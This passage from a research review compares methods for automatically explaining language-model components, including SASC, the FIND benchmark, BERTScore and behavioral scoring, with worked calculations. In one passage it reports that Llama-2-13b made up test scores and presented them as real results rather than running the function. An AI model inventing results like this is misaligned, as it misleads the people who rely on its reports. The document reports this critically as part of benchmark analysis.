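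For the noisy setting, Singh and colleagues added random numbers from a bell curve to the module's responses. The noise had a standard deviation of 3σ_f, three times that of the responses themselves. If the noise is independent of the clean score, the correlation between the clean and noisy scores is

σ_f / √(σ_f² + (3σ_f)²) = 1/√10 ≈ 0.32

The ranking of phrases by noisy score still contains a little information. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 trigrams whose clean scores follow a bell curve. The clean scores of the top 50 trigrams would average 2.9σ_f above the mean if the trigrams were ranked by clean score, but only 0.9σ_f if they were ranked by noisy score.

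SASC's accuracy of 0.679 under these conditions is less impressive than it seems, because the noise was present only while SASC collected phrases for the summary. It scored the five candidates using clean responses. This probably explains why the scoring step adds more here (22 percentage points) than in the other settings (13 points each). The summaries are worse, so there is more to gain from choosing well, and the choice is as reliable as in the other settings.

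A module with noise on every response would be harder to explain. If two candidates' true scores differ by 1σ_f, and single texts again vary by 1σ_f, the better candidate scores higher about 94% of the time with clean responses, but only about 69% of the time with noise of 3σ_f on every response. Averaging repeated runs would help if the noise were different each time. The accuracy of 0.679 doesn't show how SASC would perform on such a module.

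The noisy setting helps to estimate how many keyphrases GPT-3 could work out from the default corpus alone. It seems to use the same on-topic datasets as the default setting, but with a mostly random ranking. The baseline recovered 45.6% of keyphrases in this setting. It would presumably have recovered fewer with pure noise, so 45.6% is a rough upper limit on what GPT-3 could work out from the datasets alone. The rise to 75.3% with a clean ranking must come from the module. It would be better to test this directly by giving GPT-3 30 random phrases from each dataset, without running the module, and counting how many keyphrases it names.

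### Corpus size, helper models and weaker baselines

Singh and colleagues also tried random samples of WikiText trigrams in place of the modules' own datasets. They compared the explanations with the keyphrases using BERT-score, an automatic measure of text similarity. The similarity rose with sample size and leveled off at around 100,000 trigrams, about 1% of the trigrams in WikiText.

A plateau at that size is plausible. SASC uses the top 50 phrases, so the corpus needs about 50 good ones. If one trigram in 2,000 is on topic, a sample of 100,000 contains 50 of them on average. If only one in 100,000 is on topic, the same sample would contain about one, and the other 49 phrases in the list would be off topic. The plateau appears in an average over 54 keyphrases, most of them common subjects in English text, so 100,000 trigrams may be too few for a module that might respond to a rare topic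 such as medieval falconry.

Singh and colleagues point out that SASC would have difficulty finding a mathematical explanation in a corpus with no math. Adding more text without math wouldn't help. SASC also misses patterns that three words can't show, such as a response that depends on a word's position in a long text.

Singh and colleagues also compared four sizes of GPT-3 as the helper model, from the small Ada to the large Davinci. Larger models generally wrote explanations more similar to the keyphrases. For each module, the comparison used only the most similar of five candidate explanations. This measures whether a model can write at least one good explanation, but not whether SASC would choose it, so the gain from a larger model could be bigger or smaller in a complete run.

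OpenAI has withdrawn these older helper models, so nobody can repeat the original runs exactly. A current model would probably write better summaries and test sentences, but it couldn't make up for on-topic phrases missing from the corpus.

Two other baselines did far worse than summarizing. One uses gradients, which show how small changes in the input would change the module's response, to search for text that the module scores highly. It recovered 9.3% of the keyphrases, or about five modules out of 54, even though it needs more than black-box access. The text that a module scores highest doesn't have to be a readable description. Singh and colleagues note that the poor result agrees with earlier work on using gradients to write prompts.

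Topic modeling, which looks for groups of words that tend to occur together, recovered 11.1%, or about six modules. Part of the difficulty is probably that it produces lists of words, such as "striker", "goal" and "referee", which someone still has to summarize as "sports" or "football".

The summarizing baseline is by far the strongest competitor, at 75.3%, so most of SASC's success in the default setting comes from a language model naming the theme of a list of phrases. The scoring step improves on that, but by less than SASC's lead over gradients or topic models would suggest.

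### Whether a high explanation score means a correct explanation

Because each synthetic module has a known keyphrase, researchers can test whether a low explanation score predicts a wrong explanation. Singh and colleagues plotted recovery accuracy cumulatively against the explanation score, and accuracy rose with the score in all three settings. Users can therefore reduce errors by discarding low-scoring explanations, though this leaves more modules unexplained.

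The plot is better evidence for the direction of this relationship than for any particular cutoff. When Singh and colleagues analyzed the topics of explanations for BERT's components, they left out explanations that scored below 1σ_f because they considered them less likely to be correct. That seems reasonable, but σ_f depends on the corpus, so the same cutoff can be stricter in one corpus than in another.

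Faulty scorers can also weaken the relationship between explanation score and correctness. If the "ungrammatical" module actually responds to text about language, then the explanation "language" should get a high score, but it is plotted as incorrect. The true relationship may therefore be somewhat stronger than the plot shows.

Each module tended to respond most strongly to the related texts that GPT-3 had written for its own explanation. This pattern became slightly weaker when Singh and colleagues subtracted the responses to unrelated texts. They conclude that modules don't tend to respond more negatively to the unrelated texts.

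This makes sense because GPT-3 can write about almost anything when it has to avoid a topic. Texts that are "not similar" to sports and texts that are "not similar" to physics should be about equally far from sports. Subtracting their scores therefore does little to help SASC choose the best candidate, and it adds the random variation of ten more texts.

Using one fixed set of unrelated texts for all five candidates would be a simple change. Their average would then cancel out of every comparison between candidates, and the standard error of the difference would fall from 0.63σ_f to 0.45σ_f. In the invented example, "team games" would wrongly beat "sports" about one time in eleven instead of one in six. The reported score would still be a difference between related and unrelated text, so its meaning would hardly change.

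### Agents that choose their own words

FIND's agents have no corpus. Schwettmann and colleagues tell the agent that a function returns values near 1 for words associated with one or more concepts, and ask it to work out what the function responds to by running experiments. In the prompt, they encourage it to try "a diverse and random selection of words", including common, obscure, concrete and abstract ones, and to run many tests before writing its description. The agent decides when to stop.

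In the session on road transport, GPT-4 began with "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house". Only "car" scored high. GPT-4 next tried four words for emotions, along with "bicycle" and "airplane". The middling score for "bicycle" led it to guess transport. It then tried "train", "bus" and "boat", ways of moving such as "walking" and "swimming", and a few unrelated words. Only "bus" scored high. A final batch contained "motorcycle", "scooter", "helicopter", "submarine" and "spaceship".

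GPT-4 concluded that the function is "selective for ground transportation vehicles", which is close. Much of its work was sensible, and testing boats and aircraft was the right way to find out whether the function covers all transport.

But the description is wrong in two ways that GPT-4 could have discovered during the session. A train is a ground vehicle, yet "train" scored low, so GPT-4 already had evidence for "road" over "ground" and didn't use it. It also had no evidence for limiting the description to vehicles, because it never tried words such as "highway", "driver" or "traffic light". One more batch would probably have settled that question.

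The session also depended on a lucky start, because "car" happens to belong to road transport. Schwettmann and colleagues observe that language models tend to begin with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function for The New York Times or for "arachnids and arachnology".

A rough calculation shows how serious this is. If a share *q* of the words that an agent might try belong to the concept, and it picks *n* of them at random, the chance of missing the concept altogether is

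(1 − q)ⁿ

For *q* = 1% and *n* = 25, about the number of words in the road transport session, the chance is 78%. The agent would have to try about 230 words to get it down to 10%. Agents don't pick words at random, but if they all start from the same few everyday nouns, they may do worse than random on specialized concepts.

The agents in FIND ran far fewer tests than that. GPT-4 averaged 4.1 function calls per session, usually with several words in each call. GPT-3.5 averaged 2.1 calls and the two Llama-2 models averaged 1.4, although every model had similar encouragement to run many tests.

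Llama-2 often didn't run the function. In one session on the function for journalism, the 13-billion-parameter version made up test scores of 0.8 for "dog", 0.4 for "tree" and 0.6 for "car", presented them as real results, and concluded from them that the function responds to physical objects. A failure like this shows that a model can't carry out the procedure, but it doesn't show how hard the function is to explain.

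### The effect of supplied examples

Schwettmann and colleagues also ran two versions of the test in which the model starts with the scores of ten fixed words, two on topic and eight distractors. In one version, the model must describe the scorer from these ten scores alone, which imitates MILAN, an earlier method that describes neurons in vision models from a fixed set of examples. In the other version, the model can also run its own experiments. The table gives the success rates on FIND's concept scorers, where guessing would score about 0.33.

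| Model | Own experiments only | Ten examples only | Ten examples, then experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Every model does much better with the ten examples than with its own experiments. GPT-4's success rate rises from 0.56 to 0.89, which cuts its failure rate from 44% to 11%. Schwettmann and colleagues understate this change when they call it a "small improvement" at one point. GPT-3.5 gains even more and nearly catches up with GPT-4, so GPT-4's advantage when working alone seems to come mostly from being better at finding the topic.

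The figures allow a rough guess at how often GPT-4 found it. Suppose that GPT-4 scores 0.89 whenever its own words hit the topic, as it does with supplied examples, and 0.33 whenever they don't. If it hits the topic in a share *h* of sessions, its overall score is

0.89h + 0.33(1 − h) = 0.56

which gives *h* ≈ 0.41. On these assumptions GPT-4 missed the topic completely in about three sessions out of five. The real share is probably a little different, because an agent can come close without finding the exact concept, but it would take a large error in the assumptions to make search a minor problem.

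The examples make the task easier than it may be in real use, because someone who already knew the concept chose two good words for it. Given high scores for "humidity" and "temperature" and low scores for eight unrelated words, most people would say "weather" or "climate" without running any tests. A score of 0.89 shows that GPT-4 is good at naming what two words have in common, but not how to find those words when the concept is unknown.

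Further experiments add nothing for GPT-4 and only seven points for GPT-3.5. This is more surprising, because experiments should help refine a description, for example by distinguishing road transport from transport in general. Perhaps GPT-4 didn't run the right experiments, as when it left "highway" untested. Or its descriptions may have improved without raising its score, since the grading mostly contrasts a concept with randomly chosen others. The published averages don't show which explanation is right.

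By contrast, on FIND's factual functions, such as the one that returns a country's capital, GPT-4 scored slightly higher with its own experiments (0.78) than with examples only (0.74), and highest with both (0.92). Its experiments probably did better here because suitable inputs are easier to find. Eight of the 25 relations take the name of a country, and the prompt for these functions suggests trying places, events and people. Experiments are clearly worthwhile once an agent has a suitable input.

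### Getting to on-topic text

SASC's accuracy fell by 22 points when its phrases came from a random dataset, and GPT-4's success rate rose by 33 points when Schwettmann and colleagues gave it two words on the right topic. Both results suggest that explanation methods do better when their input includes on-topic text. SASC's noisy setting is consistent with this, because noise pushes on-topic phrases out of the top 50. The sizes of the two effects aren't comparable, because the experiments used different scorers, inputs and grading.

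In SASC's default setting, the on-topic text partly gives the answer away. This is less true of FIND, because eight of the ten supplied words are distractors and the model has to use the scores to tell which words matter. Giving the answer away also doesn't explain why GPT-4 did so much worse with its own experiments, since an agent that had found two high-scoring words by itself would have had about the same information as the supplied examples contain.

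If search is the main obstacle, the obvious remedy is to combine the two methods. An agent could first run the function on a fixed list of, say, 1,000 words from many subjects, then experiment from the highest-scoring words. Scoring the list is SASC's first step with words in place of trigrams. For all 140 of FIND's concepts, it would take 140,000 calls to Vicuna, which is far more than the agents used but feasible for a small model. Schwettmann and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe computing examples as one of many tools an agent could use.

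A general vocabulary list would be a fairer source of search words than FIND's own lists, which contain ten words for every concept. A search through FIND's lists would almost always find the topic, which would overstate how well the method does on unfamiliar functions.

### Later methods

There seem to be no published results for explanation methods from 2025 or 2026 on SASC's 54 modules or FIND's 140 concept scorers, although a limited search could have missed some. The success rates from 2023 appear to be the only ones for these scorers, and they come from models that are several generations old. Researchers still cite the test sets, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, lists FIND among the benchmarks for describing parts of a network.

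The closest thing to a later result uses a different part of FIND. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) gave OpenAI models five examples of what a string function does and asked for code that reproduces it, changing only the format of the prompt. One version of GPT-3.5 scored 15.9% with plain text and 5.2% with Markdown, a simple markup for headings and lists. One version of GPT-4 ranged from 17.4% to 21.9% across formats, and another hardly changed.

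A threefold difference from formatting alone is larger than most of the differences between methods in SASC's or FIND's results. Summarizing a list of phrases may be less sensitive to format than writing code, but a fair comparison of explanation methods on concept scorers should still use more than one prompt for each method.

Researchers mostly test newer methods directly on the features of sparse autoencoders in real models. *SAGE* (2025) is an agent built on GPT-5 with separate roles for writing explanations, designing tests, analyzing the results and reviewing them. It starts with the texts that activate a feature most strongly, taken from Neuronpedia, a public platform for browsing such features. In FIND's terms, SAGE always gets examples before it runs experiments, so its results don't show whether GPT-5 could find a topic without any.

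*SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a model to write explanations and compares them with explanations on Neuronpedia, including some by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both it and SAGE use generative accuracy, which measures whether a language model can use an explanation to write new text that activates the feature. The related texts in SASC's scoring step serve much the same purpose. The synthetic modules have known keyphrases, so they would be a good place to check how often explanations with high generative accuracy are wrong.

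Some recent work builds new material with known answers, but for other purposes. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) constructs 80 artificial features that respond at three levels of strength, and pairs each feature's correct explanation with one that reverses the order of the levels. It then tests whether different scoring rules score the correct explanation higher. A rule named DAME did so for all 80 features, a rule that sorts activations into a few levels did so for 67, and rules based on yes-or-no judgments did so for at most 22.

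Yes-or-no rules did poorly because a judge who can answer only "active" or "inactive" has little reason to prefer the correct explanation to the reversed one if both name the same things and differ only in which ones matter more. FIND's road transport function is similar, with "car" near 1 and "bicycle" near the middle. SASC's explanation score uses the size of the response, so it might change if the related texts were about bicycles instead of cars, but these 80 features don't test explanation methods and nobody has reported that comparison.

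#### Recent evidence on agents and search

Newer agents might find a topic more easily than GPT-4 did in 2023. The best evidence comes from other kinds of black boxes. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) has models reverse-engineer systems such as formal languages, and finds that good queries require a model to analyze its past observations and plan ahead. GPT-4 did a little of this when it tested several forms of transport, but not when it ignored the low score for "train".

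*Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (Ashok, Thomason and May, 2026) reports a larger test on 741 Python functions. A model sees two examples of what a function returns, can then call the function with inputs it chooses, and finally has to describe what the function does. For most models, being able to call the function made no significant difference compared with seeing only the two examples, and for the rest the gain was small. The best model, Claude-4-Opus, failed to describe more than 45% of the functions accurately.

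Ashok and colleagues sorted the failed sessions of the three strongest models by cause and attributed over 90% of them to insufficient exploration or faulty reasoning. The models tended to overrate their current hypothesis and stop too early. Some of their final descriptions contradicted the outputs of their own queries. Adding advice to the prompt, such as telling the models to vary the inputs or look for counterexamples, didn't improve the results. This makes it less surprising that encouraging models to run many tests had so little effect in FIND.

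Almost any valid input to a Python function reveals something about what the code does, whereas most words given to a concept scorer reveal only that the scorer isn't about them. The later models are also much better than GPT-4 at many other tasks, so these results don't predict how they would do on FIND. The results do suggest that a stronger model won't necessarily search more widely when it can.

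Training may work better than advice. Ashok and colleagues trained models with a critic, a second copy of the same model that is given the true description of the function and rewards useful queries. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way matched GPT-5-mini. The method needs functions with known descriptions, which synthetic scorers provide. A builder could train an agent's search on some of FIND's concepts and test it on others, as long as near-duplicates such as "cemeteries and graves" and "burials graves and memorials" are in the same set.

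## Deciding whether a recovered explanation matches the keyphrase

For the keyphrase "derogatory", SASC returned "negative language and criticism", which Singh and colleagues counted as a failure. The explanation is too broad because it covers both derogatory remarks and criticism that insults no one, such as "the second act drags" in a play review. Whether that makes it wrong depends on the rule for comparing explanations with keyphrases. The SASC and FIND teams used several such rules, and this explanation would pass some and fail others.

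### Word patterns with a human check

For SASC's accuracy figures, a program first labels each explanation, and a person then corrects the mistakes. The program converts the explanation to lowercase and searches it for patterns that Singh and colleagues listed for each module. For example, an explanation for "crime" passes if it contains "crime" or "criminal". The person checks whether the explanation and the correct answer are "essentially equivalent".

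Some lists accept loosely related words. "Home" and "house" count as matches for "shelter", so "home decoration" would pass for a module about people who need emergency housing. "Help" counts for "rescue", and "needs" counts for "hunger". The modules for "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" share one list, as do those for "sexist" and "feminism", so the program can't distinguish an explanation from its opposite. The grammar list includes "linguistic" but not "language". SASC's answer of "language" for "ungrammatical" failed, but "linguistic features", which is hardly more specific, would have passed the program.

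Other matches are coincidences of spelling. Patterns such as "sarcas" and "grammat" only work if the program matches parts of words, which also lets short patterns match unrelated words.

| Keyphrase | Pattern on its list | Also occurs in |
|---|---|---|
| computers | ai | explaining, campaign |
| sports | sport | transport |
| math | math | aftermath |
| entity | thing | something, clothing |
| good | like | dislike |
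| subjective | bias | unbiased |

The accidental matches in the last two rows are the worst because they are the opposite of the keyphrase. SASC's explanation "defining or explaining something" is a fair paraphrase of "definition", but it would also match the lists for "computers" and "entity".

The person should catch matches like these, and Singh and colleagues describe the program's errors as relatively rare. They don't report how many labels the person changed, or whether the person knew which method had produced each explanation. With 54 modules and three runs each, one label changes a method's accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. SASC leads the summarizing baseline by 13 points in the default setting, or about 21 labels, so a few doubtful labels wouldn't erase its lead. Generous patterns also raise both methods' accuracy by similar amounts, unless one method produces longer explanations,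 which have more chances to match. I would therefore trust the comparison between methods more than the 88% figure.

"Negative language and criticism" contains none of the patterns for "derogatory", which include "offensive", "toxic", "abusive" and "insult". The person did not overturn the failure. If SASC had returned the same words for the module with the keyphrase "negative", which represents bad film reviews, the program would have accepted them.

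A human check could also record more than right or wrong. Two people who don't know which method produced an explanation could label it as equivalent to the keyphrase, broader, narrower or different. They would label "negative language and criticism" as broader, and readers could decide how much credit that deserves.

### BERTScore

Singh and colleagues also used BERTScore, an automatic measure that needs no word lists. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed it for machine translation and image captions, where older measures mostly count shared words. In their example, the reference sentence is "people like foreign cars". Two older measures score a worse match, "people like visiting places abroad", above "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first sentence shares more words with the reference.

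BERTScore compares meanings through embeddings of single tokens. A language model gives every token in both texts a vector that depends on the surrounding words. Each token is then matched with the most similar token in the other text. For a keyphrase *k* and an explanation *e*,

R = average over tokens in k of the highest cosine with any token in e

P = average over tokens in e of the highest cosine with any token in k

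F = 2PR / (P + R)

*R* is a kind of recall, which falls if the explanation leaves out part of the keyphrase. *P* is a kind of precision, which falls if the explanation adds something not in the keyphrase.

If the keyphrase is one word and each word is one token, *R* is the highest cosine between the keyphrase and any word in the explanation, and *P* is the average cosine over all the explanation's words. Suppose SASC returns "negative language and criticism" for the keyphrase "derogatory", and the cosines are 0.7 for "negative", 0.5 for "language", 0.3 for "and", and 0.7 for "criticism". Then *R* is 0.7, *P* is 0.55 and *F* is about 0.62. If SASC had returned only "negative criticism", and the cosines stayed the same, *F* would be 0.70. The shorter phrase is no closer in meaning, but it omits the two words that lowered the average. BERTScore may therefore penalize SASC's wordier explanations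 even when they are accurate.

Comparing short keyphrases is also an unusual use of the measure. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the output of 363 translation and captioning systems, which mostly write whole sentences. A single word such as "derogatory" lacks the context that a sentence would give the model.

A score of 0.62 isn't a verdict either. Zhang and colleagues found that raw scores fall in a narrow range, and they suggest subtracting a baseline *b*, the average score for randomly paired sentences:

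rescaled score = (F − b) / (1 − b)

Rescaling makes scores easier to read but doesn't change their order. Singh and colleagues don't state whether they rescaled theirs, so SASC's average of 0.712 in the default setting is useful mainly for comparison with other averages, such as the gradient baseline's 0.351.

For those comparisons, Singh and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation between BERTScore and accuracy, meaning that average BERTScore rises whenever average accuracy does. Their published figures mostly support this. In the default setting, SASC, its variants and the baselines rank in the same order on both measures. Across the three settings, SASC and the summarizing baseline have six results, and the two measures agree on the order of 12 of the 15 possible pairs. In one of the exceptions, the summarizing baseline in the default setting has higher accuracy than SASC with a noisy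 module (0.753 against 0.679) but a lower BERTScore (0.622 against 0.669). In all three exceptions, the difference in BERTScore is no larger than the standard error of the baseline's BERTScore, so the disagreements may be due to chance.

Even if the averages agree, BERTScore may not be able to grade a single explanation. Suppose that correct explanations score 0.75 on average and wrong ones 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in both groups. A cutoff of 0.60 would mislabel 16% of each group. But a method whose accuracy is ten percentage points higher than another's would score 0.03 higher on average, and the random error in an average over 162 explanations is only about 0.01. BERTScore could therefore rank methods fairly well without showing whether a particular explanation, such as "negative language and criticism", is correct.

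### The nearest answer on the list

A cutoff is unnecessary if the explanation only has to be closer to its own answer than to the others. Singh and colleagues ran this check by using bge-large, another embedding model, to measure the similarity between each of SASC's default-setting explanations and the correct answers for all 54 modules. The explanation's own answer was the nearest 81.5% of the time and among the nearest two 88.9% of the time. Random guessing would be right less than 2% of the time. Accuracy judged by human inspection was 88.3%.

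Feldhus and Kopf call it straightforward to compare the embeddings of a description and a known label. The retrieval check also compares the description with other labels. This makes the result easier to interpret than a similarity score alone, but the result then depends on which labels are in the list.

Repeated keyphrases may explain much of the gap between 81.5% and 88.3%. The check found 44 of the 54 modules' answers on the first try and 48 within two. If the check used keyphrases, the two "Hillary" answers would be equally close to any explanation, and a program that takes the first of two tied answers would always get the second module wrong. Four repeated keyphrases would cause four such errors, which matches the difference between 44 and 48. That could be a coincidence, since near-repeats such as "sports" and "sports news" can also swap places. Similar totals also don't show that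 the retrieval check and the person accepted the same explanations.

For the explanation "negative language and criticism", the closest competing keyphrases on the list are "toxic" and "negative". Because the explanation contains the word "negative", there is a good chance that it matches that keyphrase most closely and fails. If "negative" were not on the list, the same explanation of the same module might well pass.

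The check can be too generous when a keyphrase has no close neighbors in the list. "Emergency supplies from abroad" would probably be closer to "hunger" than to "physics", but it doesn't correctly describe either. Adding more keyphrases, including broader and narrower versions of each one, would make the check stricter. FIND's list already includes such versions for transport.

### Picking one word out of three

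FIND tests whether a reader can use the explanation to recognize the right kind of input. An evaluator model receives the explanation and three words, one on the function's topic and two from other functions. For Greek mythology, the words might be "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU". The evaluator picks the word that best fits the explanation. Schwettmann and colleagues repeat this with ten sets of words for each function. They call it a unit test, after the small automatic checks that programmers write for their code.

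An evaluator that ignored the explanation would be right a third of the time, so the scores need adjusting before they can be compared with SASC's. For a score *s*,

adjusted score = (s − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3)

The adjusted score is the share of questions that the evaluator could answer from the explanation, assuming it guessed at the rest. This adjustment lowers GPT-4's score from 0.56 to 0.34 when it runs its own experiments, but only from 0.89 to 0.84 when it is given examples.

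Ten questions are too few to judge a single explanation. Schwettmann and colleagues mark above-chance scores in green in their examples. An evaluator given an explanation with no information would still get at least four answers right, and so earn a green mark, 44% of the time. Averages over 140 functions are much more reliable.

#### The evaluator

Schwettmann and colleagues' evaluator, a fine-tuned copy of Vicuna, picked the right word 98.1% of the time when given correct descriptions of the concept functions, slightly more often than GPT-4 (96.4%). Evaluator errors therefore account for only about two percentage points of a method's failure rate, at least when the descriptions are clear.

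Schwettmann and colleagues fine-tuned the evaluator on 30,000 practice questions about FIND's own functions. A third of these covered the concept functions, or about 50 questions for each of the 200 single and combined concepts. The evaluator may have learned which words go with which FIND concept, so it could pick the right word from a vague description that merely resembles a familiar one. Anyone using it on keyphrases outside FIND would also need to check it again first.

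A comparison with human judges suggests that this didn't inflate the scores much. For 25 concept functions, three people answered each question that the evaluator had answered about GPT-4's descriptions. Their average score was 0.708 and the evaluator's was 0.660, so the evaluator was, if anything, slightly stricter. The human and evaluator scores for individual functions had a rank correlation of 0.904.

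Because the people answered the same easy questions, the correlation doesn't show that the task can separate good descriptions from nearly good ones. GPT-4 and even GPT-3.5 scored above 95% on correct descriptions without any fine-tuning, so a researcher today could probably use an ordinary model with public weights and skip the training.

#### Descriptions that are too broad

A vague description can score almost as well as the correct one. Suppose a method answers "transportation" for the function whose concept is road transport. The evaluator will pick "car" over "skiing" and "GPU" as easily as it would with the right answer. It can only go wrong if one of the other two words comes from the concepts for transport in general, rail transport or air transport. If the other two words are drawn evenly from the remaining 139 concepts, this happens in about 4% of questions. The evaluator still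 has a roughly even chance on those questions, so the vague answer lowers accuracy by about two percentage points on average.

Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that the test tolerates vague descriptions and minor inaccuracies, but say it is more sensitive to small differences than having a language model compare two descriptions directly. When they asked GPT-4 to make such comparisons, it judged that "transportation" and "road transportation" described the same function. It also rated two descriptions of a function that returns capitals as highly similar, although only one mentioned an exception for South America.

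Both claims can be true, because the sensitivity of the three-word test depends on the choice of words. If the options were "car", "train" and "airplane", the explanation "road transportation" would identify "car" as the answer, while "transportation" would fit all three. But FIND draws its distractors at random, so questions like this are rare. Replacing one of the two random distractors in every question with a word from a neighboring concept would make the test better at separating such similar explanations, with almost no extra work.

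Under FIND's rule, a question about SASC's "derogatory" module might offer an insult, a phrase about physics and a phrase about clean water. An evaluator given the explanation "negative language and criticism" would pick the insult. The keyphrases most likely to be confused with "derogatory" are "negative", "toxic" and "sexist", and at least one of them would appear as a distractor in about 11% of questions. If the evaluator got half of those wrong, the explanation would score about 0.94. An explanation that failed under SASC's rule would therefore get close to full marks under FIND's, which is another reason not to compare 0.89 on FIND with 0.883 on SASC.

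### Predicting the module's scores

Behavioral grading checks the explanation against the module's responses rather than against the keyphrase. As in OpenAI's scoring of neuron descriptions, an evaluator predicts those responses from the explanation, and a program compares the predictions with the real ones.

The common versions differ in what the evaluator has to predict, as *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) sets out in a study of how much such scores depend on the details of the procedure:

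- Simulation is OpenAI's version, which predicts the activation at every token and uses the correlation as the score.
- In detection, the evaluator decides whether a whole text activates the feature. The score is the area under the ROC curve.
- In fuzzing, it decides whether particular tokens in a text activate the feature.

A synthetic module returns one number per text, so detection fits it best. A builder could also use simulation by predicting one score per text instead of one per token. Fuzzing would require a module that scores each token separately.

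Oikarinen and colleagues reduce nearly all such evaluations to four choices: how to measure agreement, where the predictions come from, whether to score whole inputs or parts of them, and which inputs to use. They add that the inputs should differ from those that produced the explanation. For SASC, this would mean grading the explanation on texts other than the trigrams that the helper model summarized.

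The measure determines whether an overly broad explanation scores well. Suppose a collection has 10,000 words, of which 100 concern road transport and another 200 concern other kinds of transport. A scorer responds to exactly the 100 road words. The table shows how two explanations score based on their yes-or-no predictions. Intersection over union is the number of words that both the explanation and the scorer select, divided by the number that at least one of them selects.

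| Explanation | Area under ROC curve | F1 | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| road transport | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| transportation | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

If an explanation wrongly covers 200 of the 9,900 words that the scorer ignores, the ROC area hardly changes, because those words are only 2% of the ignored ones. F1 and intersection over union fall sharply, because the same 200 words are two-thirds of what the explanation covers. Oikarinen and colleagues tested measures on explanations that are too broad and on ones that are too narrow. The ROC area, which is the usual score for detection, failed, while five measures passed both tests: F1, intersection over union, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

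#### Scores that don't depend on the explanation

A good behavioral score can also come from clues in the test material. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing results for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The test texts on which a feature fires are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation is on the middle token. Chen tested a rule that outputs yes whenever the middle token is marked, without using the explanation. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating texts, was 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models given the explanations.

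The rule's exact score is a little uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks and Chen had to reconstruct them from the code. With the marks placed at random in non-activating texts, the rule scores 0.880, and its advantage over the language models is no longer statistically clear. There is also little sign that the models used the clue, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. The finding is that a high score on this material isn't enough to show that an explanation is good, not that the stored scores are false.

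*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* also lists reliance on superficial cues among the failures that common evaluations can hide. Chen recommends two controls: reporting the best score that any rule can get on the same items without the explanation, and shuffling the explanations so that the evaluator grades each feature using another feature's description. On ordinary passages cut at random points, where the middle token no longer reveals the answer, one evaluator's simulation score was 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. That gap is much better evidence that the evaluator used the explanations.

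Both controls would be easy to run on synthetic modules. The danger there is that on-topic and off-topic texts come from different sources, such as a helper model and Wikipedia, and so differ in length or style. Chen gives a limit for any rule that uses only such a property:

balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + D) / 2

*D* is the largest difference between the two groups in the probability that a text's value of the property falls in any one set of values. Suppose the rule can only check whether a text has more than 12 words, and 80% of on-topic texts and 30% of off-topic texts do. *D* is then 0.5, and the rule can reach a balanced accuracy of 0.75 without using the explanation. If the two groups have the same distribution of lengths, *D* is 0 and the rule's balanced accuracy can be no higher than 0.5.

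FIND's three-word test mostly avoids this problem because the right word and the distractors are of the same kind. However, the evaluator should see only one question at a time. If it saw all ten questions for a function, it could look for the topic that appears in every set of three and answer correctly without an explanation.

#### The choice of texts

To grade the explanation "negative language and criticism" by the module's behavior, a researcher would need to test the module on insults, milder criticism and neutral text. If the "derogatory" module scores "the second act drags" almost as high as a personal insult, the explanation predicts the module's behavior well and describes it better than the keyphrase does.

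If the module responds only to insults, an explanation that covers both insults and mild criticisms is too broad, but its grade depends on the mix of test texts. With equal numbers of insults and mild criticisms, only half of the texts it covers activate the module, so its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67. With nine insults for every mild criticism, its F1 is 0.95. Researchers who grade explanations this way should therefore include plenty of near misses and publish the texts with the scores.

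## What success on synthetic scorers says about real neurons

Some neurons in a trained network may track a single topic as closely as SASC's "sports" module does, but others respond to several things at once or to something nobody could name in a few words.

### What the synthetic sets leave out

Feldhus and Kopf attribute polysemanticity to superposition, in which a network stores very many concepts as combinations of neurons, so each neuron takes part in many of them. FIND's 60 two-concept functions are a mild case of polysemanticity because both concepts have names. A real neuron may have more than two meanings, including some that have no name.

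Other parts of a network respond to position or structure. Feldhus and Kopf mention attention heads (which move information between tokens) that specialize in neighboring tokens or grammatical relations. One of the 31 BERT components with human labels is labeled "Repetitive structure detector", but SASC described it as "versions or translations". Three-word phrases have hardly any room for a repeated structure, so SASC had little chance of finding the pattern. According to the notes to the SASC team's code, as copied on Ecosyste.ms' *automated-brain-explanations* page, SASC is worse than OpenAI's method at patterns that depend on order.

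Weak responses can matter too. One neuron that GPT-4 described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday". But Huang and colleagues found a sentence in which it did not fire on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. SASC would probably miss most such behavior because it describes only a module's largest responses.

| Property of real modules | SASC's 54 modules | FIND's 200 concept scorers |
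|---|---|---|
| Several unrelated meanings | No | Two meanings in 60 of them |
| Dependence on position or long context | No | No |
| Meaning in weaker responses | Yes, but the grading ignores it | For a few borderline words |
| No short description | No | No |
| Effects on the rest of a network | No | No |

Singh and colleagues state that SASC assumes a short description exists. Every synthetic module meets this assumption, so the tests can't show what a method does when there is no correct short answer. In that case, a reliable method would return an explanation with a low score rather than a plausible phrase with a high score.

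### SASC's scores on BERT and the brain

Singh and colleagues also ran SASC on modules without known answers. For BERT, they used "transformer factors", 1,500 recurring patterns that earlier researchers had extracted from the model's activations. Each factor has a separate strength at each of 13 layers. The mean explanation score was 1.77σ_f, and scores tended to be lower in deeper layers.

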